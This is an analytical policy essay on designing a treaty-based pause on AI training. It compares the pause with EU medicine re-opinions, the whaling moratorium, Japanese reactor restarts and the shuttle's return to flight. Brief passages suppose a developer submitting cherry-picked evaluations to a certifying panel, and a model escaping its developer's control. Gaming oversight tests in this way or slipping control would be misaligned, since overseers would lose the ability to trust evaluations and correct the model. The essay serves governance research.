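Translarna is a medicine for some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. It had a one-year conditional authorisation, which the EU grants to promising medicines with incomplete data. Duchenne UK's *Access to treatments* reports that a new study failed to confirm that Translarna was effective.

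The CHMP advised against renewal in 2023. The manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its opinion in January 2024. In May the Commission returned the opinion to the committee. According to EMA, the Commission asked whether the data were comprehensive enough to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. It also wanted the committee to consider additional data from patients in ordinary care, including three recent publications.

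The committee reviewed the new material and repeated its negative opinion in June. PTC asked for another re-examination, which ended in October with the same result. EMA's *Translarna* explains that the last round of assessment had still not confirmed that the drug was effective. On 28 March 2025, PTC Therapeutics (2025) announced that the Commission had adopted the committee's opinion.

Translarna stayed on the market throughout. RTTNews reported in May 2024 that it would remain available under its existing authorisation (*PTC Therapeutics says European Commission returns Translarna opinion to CHMP for re-evaluation*). The Commission's request therefore had much the same practical effect as rejecting the advice, at least for the ten months until its final decision.

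If the Commission had formally rejected the January opinion and renewed the authorisation, it would have needed scientific reasons good enough to meet the test in the Pfizer case, but it needed only questions to send the opinion back. Sending an opinion back is therefore attractive to a decision-maker who dislikes the experts' answer but can't refute it.

The Commission may have had better motives than that, since patients and their families had a strong interest in the drug and new data had appeared. The Commission also wasn't responsible for the whole delay. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled on the interests of outside experts in a case about another medicine. The agency responded by convening a new advisory group for Translarna, so part of the assessment would probably have started again anyway.

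The stakes were also limited. The committee mainly objected that nobody had confirmed the drug worked, so ten more months on sale might waste money and raise false hopes but were unlikely to cause a disaster. After ending the authorisation, the Commission pointed out that individual countries could still use exceptions in EU law to let patients continue treatment.

### What remittal would do to a pause

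Sending a case back to the experts usually keeps the existing situation in place while they reconsider. Patients could continue to get Translarna because it was already on sale, but they had to wait for lecanemab, which was not. In an AI pause, returning a certificate to the panel would keep training halted.

EU law gives the Commission considerable freedom to ask for another opinion. In *Pharos SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), the European Court of Justice allowed it to seek a second opinion on a veterinary medicine because the case was complex and sensitive, even though the relevant regulation did not mention second opinions.

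A dispute over genetically modified maize shows how long the process can last when the status quo is a ban. The seed company Pioneer wanted permission to grow maize 1507 in the EU. The General Court of the European Union (2013) records that the European Food Safety Authority gave its first opinion, which was favourable, on 19 January 2005. After member states raised concerns, the Commission asked for another opinion in July 2006. The authority confirmed its findings in November, less than four months later.

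In January 2007 Pioneer called on the Commission to put a proposal to the governments. In September 2013 the court ruled that the Commission had failed to act. García Molyneux quotes the court's warning that the Commission may not "in a dilatory manner" keep requesting opinions "pending the arrival of new scientific data". The ruling required the Commission to move the application to the next stage, but the maize was still not authorised.

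The experts gave the same answer when the Commission asked them to reconsider maize 1507, lecanemab and Translarna. Three cases are too few to show that asking again is usually pointless, but they suggest that it is a more reliable way to gain time than to change the experts' minds.

Researchers publish new AI results every week, so a state that opposed resumption could nearly always find one that the panel had not considered and ask it to reconsider. If the panel needed five months each time, about as long as the CHMP spent on Translarna between May and October 2024, three returns would add fifteen months to the pause.

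The delay could also make the panel's assessment out of date. At the historical rate of progress in algorithms, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about four in fifteen months. After fifteen months, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore produce a model that would have needed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the panel first examined the application. The states would have a valid reason to ask for another assessment, but largely because they had waited. Strict limits on algorithm research would slow this progress but probably not stop it.

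Pioneer could go to court, but a company caught in the same loop under an AI treaty would need a tribunal with the power to order a vote.

Remittal would not always keep training halted, because a treaty might give the panel other kinds of decision to make.

| Panel's finding, sent back by the states | What continues meanwhile if nothing changes |
|---|---|
| The conditions for resuming training are met | The halt |
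| The conditions for resuming training are not met | The halt |
| A temporary permission to train should not be renewed | Training, if the permission stays valid as it did for Translarna |
| The training limit is too high and should come down | Training up to the old limit |

The temporary permission is the most worrying case. Suppose the states let training resume for a year, the panel then finds signs that developers are losing control of their models, and the states ask it to reconsider. If the permission stayed valid for another ten months, a developer could probably finish a large training run before the panel replied. For renewals, a treaty could suspend training while the panel reconsiders. If the panel had been wrong, the main harm would be idle chips and a few months' delay.

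## How were halts in whaling, nuclear power and spaceflight lifted or kept?

Whaling fleets, Japanese nuclear reactors and the American space shuttle were already in use when they stopped, and somebody then had to decide whether they could start again. In that respect they are closer to an AI pause than new European medicines are, which stay off the market until somebody approves them. The shuttle flew again within two and a half years. Most of the reactors Japan had in 2011 are still idle or closed for good, and the halt in commercial whaling has lasted forty years.

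### Whaling: a date for a review, but no test to pass

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for the states that belong to a 1946 whaling treaty. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. *The 'moratorium'*, the commission's history of the halt, describes two difficulties behind the vote. Scientists knew too little about many whale populations for members to agree on safe limits, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

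The zero limits are in paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule, an annex to the treaty that binds the members (International Whaling Commission, *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule*, 2019). Changing the Schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast. According to a 1994 press release from the International Whaling Commission, the members promised in 1982 that by 1990 at the latest they would assess how the halt had affected whale stocks and "consider modification of the provision".

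The whaling moratorium did not specify how healthy a stock had to be before hunting could resume. A government that studied the evidence in 1990 and then voted to keep the catch limit at zero would have kept its promise. The halt would also continue by default, because a deadlocked vote would leave the catch limits at zero.

#### How the catch-limit method works

The Scientific Committee, which advises the member states, spent more than eight years developing a new way of setting catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure, so the 1990 date passed without a decision. The procedure needs only past catches and survey estimates of the number of whales, because the committee had learned not to count on better data.

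In simplified form, the yearly catch limit L for a population is

L = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

where P is the number of whales now, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling began, and μ measures how fast the population can grow. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. Suppose there were once 100,000 whales, 80,000 remain and μ is 0.02. The limit is then 1,248 whales a year. With 60,000 whales left, it falls to 216. A population smaller by a quarter therefore gets a limit smaller by more than four fifths.

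Nobody knows D and μ exactly, so a computer calculates L for many combinations that fit the data and picks a figure slightly below the middle of the range. Poor surveys widen the range and usually lower the limit, which gives whalers a reason to pay for good ones. The committee tested the procedure in simulations spanning 100 years, including cases where surveyors overcounted whales or whalers underreported their catch.

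Much of this resembles what an AI panel would have to do. The committee assumed its data would be bad and decided in advance how to respond to uncertainty. But it could simulate a century of whaling because biologists understand roughly how whale populations grow. Nobody has a comparable model of how a much more capable AI system would behave.

#### The refusal and the resignation

The committee, which had about a hundred members, backed the procedure unanimously, but the member states declined to adopt it at their 1993 meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, the British scientist who chaired the committee, resigned as chair. In The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, he said that the reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political". In his resignation letter, he asked what the point of a scientific committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice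 on such an important matter "with contempt".

Hammond also stressed that adopting the procedure would not have committed anyone to ending the halt. Governments would still have had to debate whether whales could be killed humanely and how international observers would check the catch. In terms of a two-key design, the committee had finished the test for issuing certificates but had not yet certified any hunt, and the states refused to accept even the test.

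The member states accepted the procedure a year later, in the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). The resolution describes almost exactly a two-key design. The Scientific Committee would calculate each catch limit by the agreed procedure, the member states would have to approve it, and the limit for every other population would be zero. But the states agreed not to use the procedure until they had settled a wider set of rules, including an inspection and observation scheme, and written everything into the Schedule.

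#### Twelve more years of negotiation

Negotiators met in working groups and expert groups until 2006 to discuss the wider rules, called the Revised Management Scheme. They argued over how many observers to put on boats, how often whalers should report, and who would pay. They also considered a register of DNA from every whale killed, so that inspectors could check meat on sale against it.

In 2004 the commission's chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package that included a phased return to commercial whaling. Whalers would be limited to waters under national jurisdiction for an initial period of perhaps five years, and paragraph 10(e) would lapse on a set day. Some governments found the package's measures on animal welfare and research whaling too weak. Others objected to any link between completing the rules and lifting the halt.

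Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast and got 23, with five abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse. At the same annual meeting, the members passed a declaration, by 33 votes to 32, that called the moratorium no longer necessary. The declaration had no effect on the limits, because changing them required three quarters of the votes.

A last attempt at a broad compromise on whaling failed in 2010. The International Whaling Commission (2010) recorded that catch limits and international trade were the hardest points to settle. It was also unclear how to treat stocks for which the established scientific procedures had not yet produced advice, so some of the limits under discussion lacked the scientific finding that the 1994 resolution required.

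#### Did the states move the goalposts?

Whaling countries say the anti-whaling majority kept adding requirements for lifting the halt. The 1982 decision to stop commercial whaling mentioned only the state of whale stocks. The treaty requires changes to its Schedule to be based on scientific findings, and it lists an orderly whaling industry among its aims. Once the scientists had a method for setting catch limits, the majority asked for inspections, then for DNA registers and rules on animal suffering. According to The Independent, the anti-whaling group wanted to prolong the halt indefinitely, however healthy the stocks were.

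*Politics and science in the whaling debate*, an early letter to The Independent, defended the other side by asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the commission. It added that nobody outside the committee had yet established that the committee's simulations were right. A better argument is that the demand for inspection was partly scientific, because a catch limit does little good if nobody knows the catch, and the procedure itself uses past catches as data. In 1994 the members had just learned that the Soviet Union had failed to report large numbers of the whales it killed, including blue, humpback and right whales. Hammond had already accepted that inspection must come before any hunting.

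The demand for inspectors looks legitimate. The governments that refused to link the rules to an end of the halt are much harder to defend, because they asked whalers to meet conditions without offering anything in return. Those governments may have had good moral reasons to oppose whaling, but they could have stated them in 1982. An AI treaty risks the same dispute if it promises a review of the evidence but omits the political grounds on which states may still refuse to let training resume.

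#### Leaving instead of winning the vote

The whaling halt never covered every country. A member that objects to a change in the treaty's Schedule within a fixed period is not bound by it, and Norway objected. In 1993 it allowed its whalers to catch 296 minke whales, 160 for sale and 136 for research. Japan had withdrawn its objection and hunted under scientific whaling permits, which the treaty allows each government to issue.

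In September 2018 the members declared that the commission's purpose was now to conserve whales. Japan announced in December that it would leave, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic. From Japan's point of view, leaving freed it from limits that neither science nor negotiation had changed since 1986.

Of the three cases in this section, whaling is the most similar to an AI treaty, since it has an international scientific body and a halt that continues unless states vote to lift it. But most member states had no whaling industry and lost nothing by keeping the halt, whereas nearly every country would give something up under a long AI pause. A state that left an AI treaty to train a dangerous system could also harm everybody, while one that leaves to hunt whales mainly affects the whales near its coast.

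### Japan's reactors: a legal permission and a customary one

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, all of Japan's reactors went out of service. The government set up a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in 2012, and the authority issued stricter safety requirements in 2013. *The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, published by Japan's industry ministry (METI), describes the authority as a body of experts who decide "regardless of government policies". Before the accident, the ministry had housed both the promoters of nuclear power and its regulator.

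After a reactor passes the authority's review, the ministry calls it "essential to obtain understanding from local communities" before the reactor restarts. In practice, this means the consent of the host town and the governor of the prefecture (the regional government).

#### What local consent means in law

No statute requires local consent to a reactor restart in Japan. Nakazawa and Tatsumi (2021), in *Disagreeing with 'local agreement'*, write that local governments have no legal authority over restarts, yet mayors have long been powerful veto players. Their influence rests mostly on safety agreements with the power companies. These agreements provide for prior consent to a restart but are not legally binding, according to The Japan Times (2018). The new regulator's October 2012 description of its reviews referred to operators briefing local governments, which falls short of requiring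 their consent (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Japan*).

The companies wait for consent anyway, because they have to operate beside these communities for decades. But because the veto is informal, its limits are unclear. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, reports that the governor of Saga agreed to the restart of the Genkai plant but complained that the status of a governor's agreement was unclear. Eight cities and towns lay within thirty kilometres of Genkai and had to prepare emergency plans. Four of their mayors opposed the restart, but nobody was required to ask them.

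Nakazawa and Tatsumi surveyed 2,052 residents of Shizuoka, the prefecture that hosts the Hamaoka plant, in 2019. Respondents generally did not support the customary way of seeking consent. Many wanted people from a larger area to take part, and many distrusted both local politicians and experts. A campaign there had collected more than 165,000 signatures for a referendum on restarting the plant, but the prefectural assembly rejected the proposal in 2012.

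#### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, 2013 to 2025

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in Niigata Prefecture, has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also owns Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO applied in September 2013 to restart units 6 and 7, the newest, and the regulator cleared them in December 2017.

Niigata was not ready to decide. It had its own experts examine the causes of the Fukushima accident, its health effects and the evacuation plans, and they finished only in 2023. Meanwhile, security failures at the plant had given strong reasons not to trust TEPCO. An employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room, and intruder detection equipment had been out of order for long periods. The regulator barred TEPCO from operating the plant in April 2021 and lifted the ban in December 2023.

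Days later, on 1 January 2024, a large earthquake struck the nearby Noto peninsula. It revived residents' doubts about the plant and about whether they could evacuate after an accident (The Marietta Times, *Japan gets local consent, clearing a last major hurdle*, 2025). In March the industry ministry asked Niigata for its consent.

Governor Hideyo Hanazumi agreed to the restart in November 2025. His reasons, according to JAIF, included the regulator's approval, steady electricity supply, lower prices in eastern Japan and the national policy of using more nuclear power. He said, "we cannot halt the restart based merely on vague anxieties". He accepted the technical finding as it stood and decided on other grounds, which is roughly how a two-key design should work.

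Hanazumi also attached seven requests to the national government, including faster work on evacuation routes, a new safety check if new scientific findings emerged, and closer supervision of TEPCO. In December the prefectural assembly passed a vote of confidence in him. The approval was part of a wider vote on a local budget, according to Bloomberg's *Japan’s Largest Nuclear Power Plant Gets Formal Restart Approval* (2025), so members could not easily reject the restart without also rejecting other budget items. Delegates voting on whether to resume AI training could face the same problem if their vote also covered a trade agreement.

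#### The restart and the plant's present state

TEPCO planned to start unit 6 on 20 January 2026 but delayed the start because an alarm had failed to sound in a test of the control rods, which regulate the reaction. After fixing the fault, it started the reactor on the evening of 21 January, then suspended operation the next morning when another alarm sounded (Nuclear News, *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6*, 2026). Commercial operation began on 16 April, about fifty days late.

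These faults seem to have been minor, and the plan allowed for them. TEPCO was to raise output to about half, shut the reactor down for an inspection, and only then go to full power, with the regulator checking along the way (JAIF). The clearance was eight years old by then, and the restart did not rely on it alone. A certificate for a large training run could similarly require stops at set points, so that evaluators could test the partly trained model before the developer continued.

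Unit 6 is still running and produced slightly more than its rated output in October 2026. Unit 7 remains shut down, although the governor's consent covers it too. The post-Fukushima rules require each plant to build a separate backup facility that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack, for example with an aircraft. The deadline was five years after the regulator approved the detailed design of the main works. Unit 7's deadline passed on 13 October 2025, more than a month before Hanazumi agreed, and the reactor has to stay in cold shutdown until the facility is ready.

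TEPCO had expected to finish the counter-terrorism facility at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in August 2029. On 26 November 2026 it announced that it was revising even that date because part of the concrete had come out uneven, as 日本時事新聞 reports in *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026). An earlier consent would have let unit 7 run before the deadline stopped it, perhaps for about eighteen months, since TEPCO loaded its fuel in April 2024.

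Progress on the governor's requests has also been slow. A year after the consent, none of the 88 sections of evacuation road that the government plans to improve was complete, and work had begun at 24 of about fifty planned shelters (日本時事新聞, *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし*, 2026). Unit 6 kept running because the requests were commitments for the future with no consequence attached. States that want a safeguard in place before training resumes would have to make it a condition of resumption.

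#### Tsuruga: the regulator refuses

In November 2024 the regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, its first refusal under the new requirements. The owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out that a fault under the reactor building was active, meaning it might move in an earthquake. The rules forbid important parts of a plant from standing above such a fault.

The burden was on the company to show that the fault was not active, and its evidence left doubt, so the regulator refused. Local consent was irrelevant at that point because mayors and governors cannot grant the regulator's permission. The review had taken nine years, partly because the company had altered geological records in its application. The company can still apply again with better evidence.

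#### Hamaoka: manipulated earthquake data

The Hamaoka nuclear plant stands on the Pacific coast, where scientists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two reactors. One requirement was to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience.

Chubu told the regulator that it had generated twenty simulated seismic waves and chosen as representative the one closest to their average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees actually picked the wave they wanted first, then selected nineteen others that made it look average. Suppose honest simulations have an average strength of 1,000 units and range from 700 to 1,300. An engineer who prefers 800 can choose nineteen waves between 700 and 900 to make 800 look average.

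Outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and confirmed misconduct in at least 208, but had too few records to judge the other 17. The manipulation began by about 2012, and managers dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021 (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that the regulator suspended its review in December 2025 after months of investigation that began with a whistleblower's tip, and that senior managers had harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit because the review was taking so long.

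Chubu withdrew its applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. The company submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister on 26 November (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December Japanese media reported that the regulator's staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, and sanctions are expected before the end of the year (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026).

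A capable, independent regulator reviewed the application for about a decade without exposing the fraud, although it had not approved the restart either. An AI developer could do the same with less effort, by running thousands of evaluations and submitting twenty chosen to make a favourable result look typical. A panel could guard against this by choosing the tests itself or by requiring the developer to register each one before running it.

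### The space shuttle: advisers who would not certify safety

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA, the American space agency, to carry out 15 of them before shuttles flew again.

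NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, asked the retired general and astronaut Thomas Stafford to assess the agency's work on the recommendations (Return to Flight Task Group, 2004). Stafford and another former astronaut, Richard Covey, led a group of outside experts, which reported in June 2005 that NASA had met the intent of twelve recommendations and had not fully met three. The tank still shed debris, the shuttle's heat protection was not tough enough to withstand it, and astronauts could not reliably repair damage in orbit.

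The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) checked NASA's work against a list. It said it "can not, and will not, make a determination of the safety" of the next flight, because that was NASA's job. It also denied that the three failures made the shuttle unsafe, and Covey said he would be willing to fly on it (Harwood, *Board*, 2005). The findings were advisory, so the new administrator, Michael Griffin, was free to launch.

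#### An impossible condition

If a strict two-key design had made all fifteen recommendations conditions for flight, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground in 2005 and would probably never have flown again. The group concluded that the tank "will always shed debris", possibly including pieces large enough to do serious damage, so no amount of further work could have met the condition on debris.

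In that recommendation, the board had called for an aggressive programme to eliminate all debris. A lenient reader could say that NASA complied by starting one, and panel members told Harwood that the failure was partly a matter of semantics, but the group judged the programme by its result. An AI condition such as "a programme to detect deception by models" would allow the same two readings, and whether the panel issued a certificate could depend on which one applied.

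NASA also had to weigh the conditions against President George W. Bush's 2004 decision to retire the shuttle by 2010. It then dropped its long-term plan to toughen the shuttle's heat protection, since the work would have been worthwhile only over many years of flights.

#### The foam comes off again

Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, four weeks after the task group's report. Cameras added since the Columbia accident showed a piece of foam of about 0.4 kilograms breaking off the tank and missing the shuttle. It weighed more than half as much as the piece that had fatally damaged Columbia. NASA grounded the fleet the day after the launch, while Discovery was still in orbit, and the crew returned safely in August.

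The foam had come from a ramp that NASA had considered redesigning but left alone. After more than two years of analysis, the flight showed within minutes that the task group had been right about the tank. Seven of the group's members published a harsher assessment of NASA's management in August, too late to affect the launch decision.

#### The 2006 launch

NASA removed the ramp and prepared to launch again in July 2006. At the final review in June, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go". They were worried about foam on other parts of the tank, which engineers had not yet redesigned, but Griffin overruled them.

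Griffin accepted that the shuttle might be damaged but thought the crew would survive, because they could wait aboard the International Space Station for a rescue. He also argued that a longer delay would be dangerous because it would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before 2010. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal because they also considered the risk to the crew acceptable with the station as a refuge.

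A year earlier, the task group had praised NASA for putting an independent technical authority in the chief engineer's office, outside the control of the managers responsible for budgets and schedules. This protected the engineers' judgement from the shuttle programme but did not bind the administrator, who outranked both the chief engineer and the programme's managers.

Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence of who was right. If the objectors put the chance of disaster at 1 in 50 and Griffin put it at 1 in 200, a safe flight was 98% likely by their estimate and 99.5% likely by his. The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia without losing another crew, and even that record is statistically compatible with a risk of about one in eight per flight.

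The shuttle is less comparable to AI training than whaling or nuclear power is. NASA both ran the shuttle and decided when to fly it, nobody had to persuade foreign governments, and the astronauts had volunteered. NASA could also learn from minor problems in flight. A developer might get similar warnings from a training run stopped early, but if a model had already escaped its control, the developer would not get a second attempt.

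### Who held each key, and for how long they disagreed

| | Whaling | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | Space shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical finding** | Scientific Committee | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Task group in 2005; chief engineer and head of safety in 2006 |
| **Final decision** | Member states, by three quarters of votes cast | Governor, backed by the assembly | NASA administrator |
| **Could the decision-maker lawfully resume without a favourable finding?** | Not under the 1994 plan | No | Yes |
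| **From finding to decision** | No decision to resume since the 1993 recommendation | Almost eight years, including a ban of more than two and a half | Four weeks in 2005; less than three weeks in 2006 |
| **Did the evidence age?** | Yes, over decades | Yes, in several ways | Hardly |
| **Outcome** | Halt continues; Japan left | Unit 6 runs, unit 7 does not | Flights resumed twice |

The disagreement was shortest in spaceflight, where one person could end it, and longest in whaling, where 14 of 52 votes could prolong it. The difference was partly legal and partly a matter of motive. Griffin wanted to fly and had a space station to finish, whereas many members of the whaling commission were content to wait forever. Niigata falls in between because its governor could have refused indefinitely, but the national government wanted the electricity and kept asking.

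The whaling and shuttle cases also show opposite mistakes in using conditions. The whaling states accepted a scientific test but kept adding other requirements. NASA had a fixed list of conditions and resumed flights without meeting all of them. A treaty that made the panel's finding a precondition would have stopped Griffin from launching, but it would not have helped the whalers, whose obstacle was the vote.

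### How a certificate ages while states wait to vote

A certificate reflects the evidence available when the panel signs it. Between the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant's clearance in 2017 and the consent in 2025, the operator turned out to be careless about security, an earthquake gave residents new reasons for doubt, equipment sat unused for years, and the deadline for the backup facility arrived.

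The security failings came to light only because the reactors were under scrutiny for so long, so they don't count against waiting. If the reactors had restarted in 2018, the same staff would have been running them. Some of the problems that make the certificate look out of date instead show that it was too lenient when it was issued.

Whale counts also went out of date. In 2012 the Scientific Committee agreed on estimates of about 720,000 Antarctic minke whales for the late 1980s and 515,000 for 1992 to 2004. The margins of error overlap, so the population may not have fallen. But a government voting in 2005 on the older figure could have approved a hunt based on an estimate that was about 200,000 whales too high.

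Under the committee's Revised Management Procedure, a catch limit starts to shrink once the latest survey is more than about eight years old. It falls by a fifth of its original value each year until it reaches zero. Whalers can restore it by paying for a new survey.

#### Ageing in an AI certificate

AI evidence would become outdated much faster. The table below applies the historical threefold yearly gain from better algorithms to the earlier application for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. The second column gives the computation a run would have needed on the day the panel signed to match a later run at 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column gives the limit that would keep the model's ability at the level the panel examined.

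| Time since the certificate | A run at 10²⁵ FLOP is now equivalent to | Limit that keeps ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 8 years, as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 6.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

After about twenty-five months, the last column drops below 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that applied throughout the pause. Developers could then lawfully train a model as capable as the one in the application, even though the states had never voted to allow it. Restricting algorithm research would delay this, and regularly lowering the limit could prevent it. Without either measure, postponing the vote for two years would not really keep the pause in place.

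#### Expiry dates and their side effects

A treaty could make every certificate expire, say after six months, so that states always vote on fairly recent evidence. But unless the treaty also required states to vote before the certificate expired, a government that opposed resumption could force the panel to start again just by stalling.

Japan had a similar problem with the backup facilities. The five years ran from the approval of the design, even if the reactor was not allowed to operate, so a governor's delay used up the operator's time. In September 2026 the regulator changed the rule for reactors whose deadline had not yet passed. Their five years now start when the regulator completes its checks for use. Unit 6's deadline moved from September 2029 to about April 2031. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, reports that the extension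 averted a shutdown.

The change is fair to an operator waiting for consent, but it also lets unit 6 run for up to five years without the facility, when the old rule would have allowed less than three and a half. In 2019 the same regulator had insisted that late plants must stop. TEPCO's provisional completion date for unit 6 is September 2031, which would miss even the new deadline, so the regulator may again have to decide whether to enforce it.

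The whaling method avoids both problems fairly well because its limit shrinks gradually and new data restore it. An AI certificate could work the same way. It might allow 10²⁵ FLOP at first, with the limit then falling as shown in the last column of the table until the panel had checked the evidence again. Opponents could still gain something by stalling, but less than if the certificate expired all at once, and supporters would have a reason to hold the vote sooner.

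Some events would have to cancel the certificate immediately, however recent it was. If thieves copied a developer's weights the week after the panel approved its security, a gradual reduction would be much too slow. Hanazumi's request for a new safety check after important findings is similar, but it leaves open who decides which findings are important. In an AI treaty, the panel should decide, because states could otherwise use the rule to stall, as they could with remittal.

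## Who should sit on the panel, and who appoints them?

A two-key design lets a small group of experts keep AI training halted around the world, so governments and companies have a strong incentive to influence who is appointed. The more binding the panel's finding, the stronger this incentive. A government that dislikes an advisory opinion can still try to win the vote, but if training cannot resume without a certificate, it needs panel members who are sympathetic to its position.

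Opponents of resuming training gain more from controlling the panel than supporters do. A company with a certificate still needs the states' approval, but a government that wants the pause to continue, perhaps because its own developers are behind, only needs the panel to keep refusing. If certification required ten votes on a panel of fifteen, developers would find it harder to get an undeserved certificate, but six members could block a deserved one.

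Governments fight over appointments even when much less is at stake. The reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI are not binding. Even so, according to Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

### Four ways to choose the experts

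Member states can appoint the experts themselves, as they do for the UN panel from the Secretary-General's shortlist. Governments are more likely to accept findings from people they chose, but they can also refuse to choose anyone. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which gave binding rulings in trade disputes, had seven seats that member states filled by consensus. The United States objected to its rulings and blocked every new appointment from 2017. By December 2019 only one seat was filled, and the body needed three people to hear an appeal. If the AI panel also required consensus, one government could prolong a pause indefinitely by blocking appointments.

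An independent body can choose the panel's members instead. The CHMP, the EU's committee of medicines experts, sets up standing groups of specialists to advise it. Each group has twelve core members, who serve for three years and should represent different schools of thought. One of them must be an expert in clinical trial methods and statistics. Governments don't choose these specialists directly, but they still have some influence because they appoint most of the CHMP.

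Selection by lot is rarer. Under the trade agreement between the EU and South Korea, if the sides cannot agree on three arbitrators, an official draws them by lot from a list of fifteen names. One comes from the EU's nominees, one from South Korea's and one from a group of third-country nationals whom both sides accepted.

Drawing lots makes it harder to plant a particular person on the panel, but it doesn't guarantee balance. Suppose nine panelists are drawn from a pool of thirty experts, ten of whom are close to one company. Those ten would get a majority of the seats about one time in ten. If a new panel were drawn for every request, the company would have about a 42% chance of facing a friendly majority at least once in five applications. Drawing one panel and keeping it for several years would be safer.

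The European Commission selects the members of the EU's scientific panel on AI, but must try to include between one and three nationals of every country in the European Economic Area. This reassures small countries that the panel includes somebody familiar with their circumstances. It can also exclude a better candidate whose country already has three members.

### The Hopveus judgment

Experts should have no stake in the result, even if they are chosen fairly. The leading European case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), which concerned Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence.

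The CHMP advised against Hopveus in October 2019, and its French developer, D & A Pharma, requested a re-examination. The company wanted the standing advisory group on psychiatry to review the drug, but the CHMP convened an ad hoc expert group instead. That group stopped work after the company complained of irregularities, and the CHMP convened another. In April 2020 the CHMP repeated its negative opinion, and in July the Commission refused authorisation.

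Two members of the new group had ties to other drug companies. One was leading the European trial of AD 04, another treatment for alcohol dependence, and the other advised Lundbeck and Janssen on individual products. The EMA's rules allowed this. A lower court read them as even letting people who were running a trial join discussions of their own product, as long as they left before the final deliberations and the vote.

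#### What the court required

The lower court had dismissed D & A Pharma's claim, partly because nobody had shown that either expert was biased. The Court of Justice held on 14 March 2024 that a company doesn't have to prove bias, and that the authority must offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. The group's discussions were confidential, so the company could not have found out what the experts had said.

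The EMA and the Commission argued that the group had reached its conclusions collectively and that neither expert had led it. The court replied that an ordinary member can also influence a discussion. It accepted that the EMA must balance impartiality against the need for good experts, but did not accept that wanting more experts could justify inadequate restrictions. An expert who is running a company's trial is not allowed to help assess a rival product, because that company could benefit greatly if the rival product were refused.

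The lower court had also found that AD 04 was not a rival to Hopveus, because AD 04 was for patients who want to drink less and Hopveus was for those who want to stop. The Court of Justice pointed out that the same patient might switch between them, but it did not decide whether they were rivals.

The court annulled the refusal for a different reason. In its published guidelines, the EMA had promised to consult the relevant standing group if a company asked in good time and gave reasons. The CHMP instead chose experts to suit the questions it wanted to ask, without first finding that alcohol dependence fell mainly outside psychiatry. This part of the ruling is at least as useful for an AI treaty as the part on conflicts, because a panel that picks new advisers for each application can steer the answer without appointing anyone biased. A standing group makes that harder.

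#### What happened to other medicines

The ruling affected several drugs besides Hopveus. Neurology advisers had met to discuss the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab three days before the ruling, and Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports that the EMA annulled their advice. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Meeting highlights from the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2024), the agency also convened new experts for the eye medicine Syfovre and moved its assessment back to day 180. The same ruling led to a new advisory group for Translarna.

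In June 2024 the Commission reopened its 2018 refusal of the cancer drug Aplidin without waiting for a final court judgment. Miñano reports in *Deadly prices* (2024) that one of the advisers co-owned a patent on a treatment for the same cancer.

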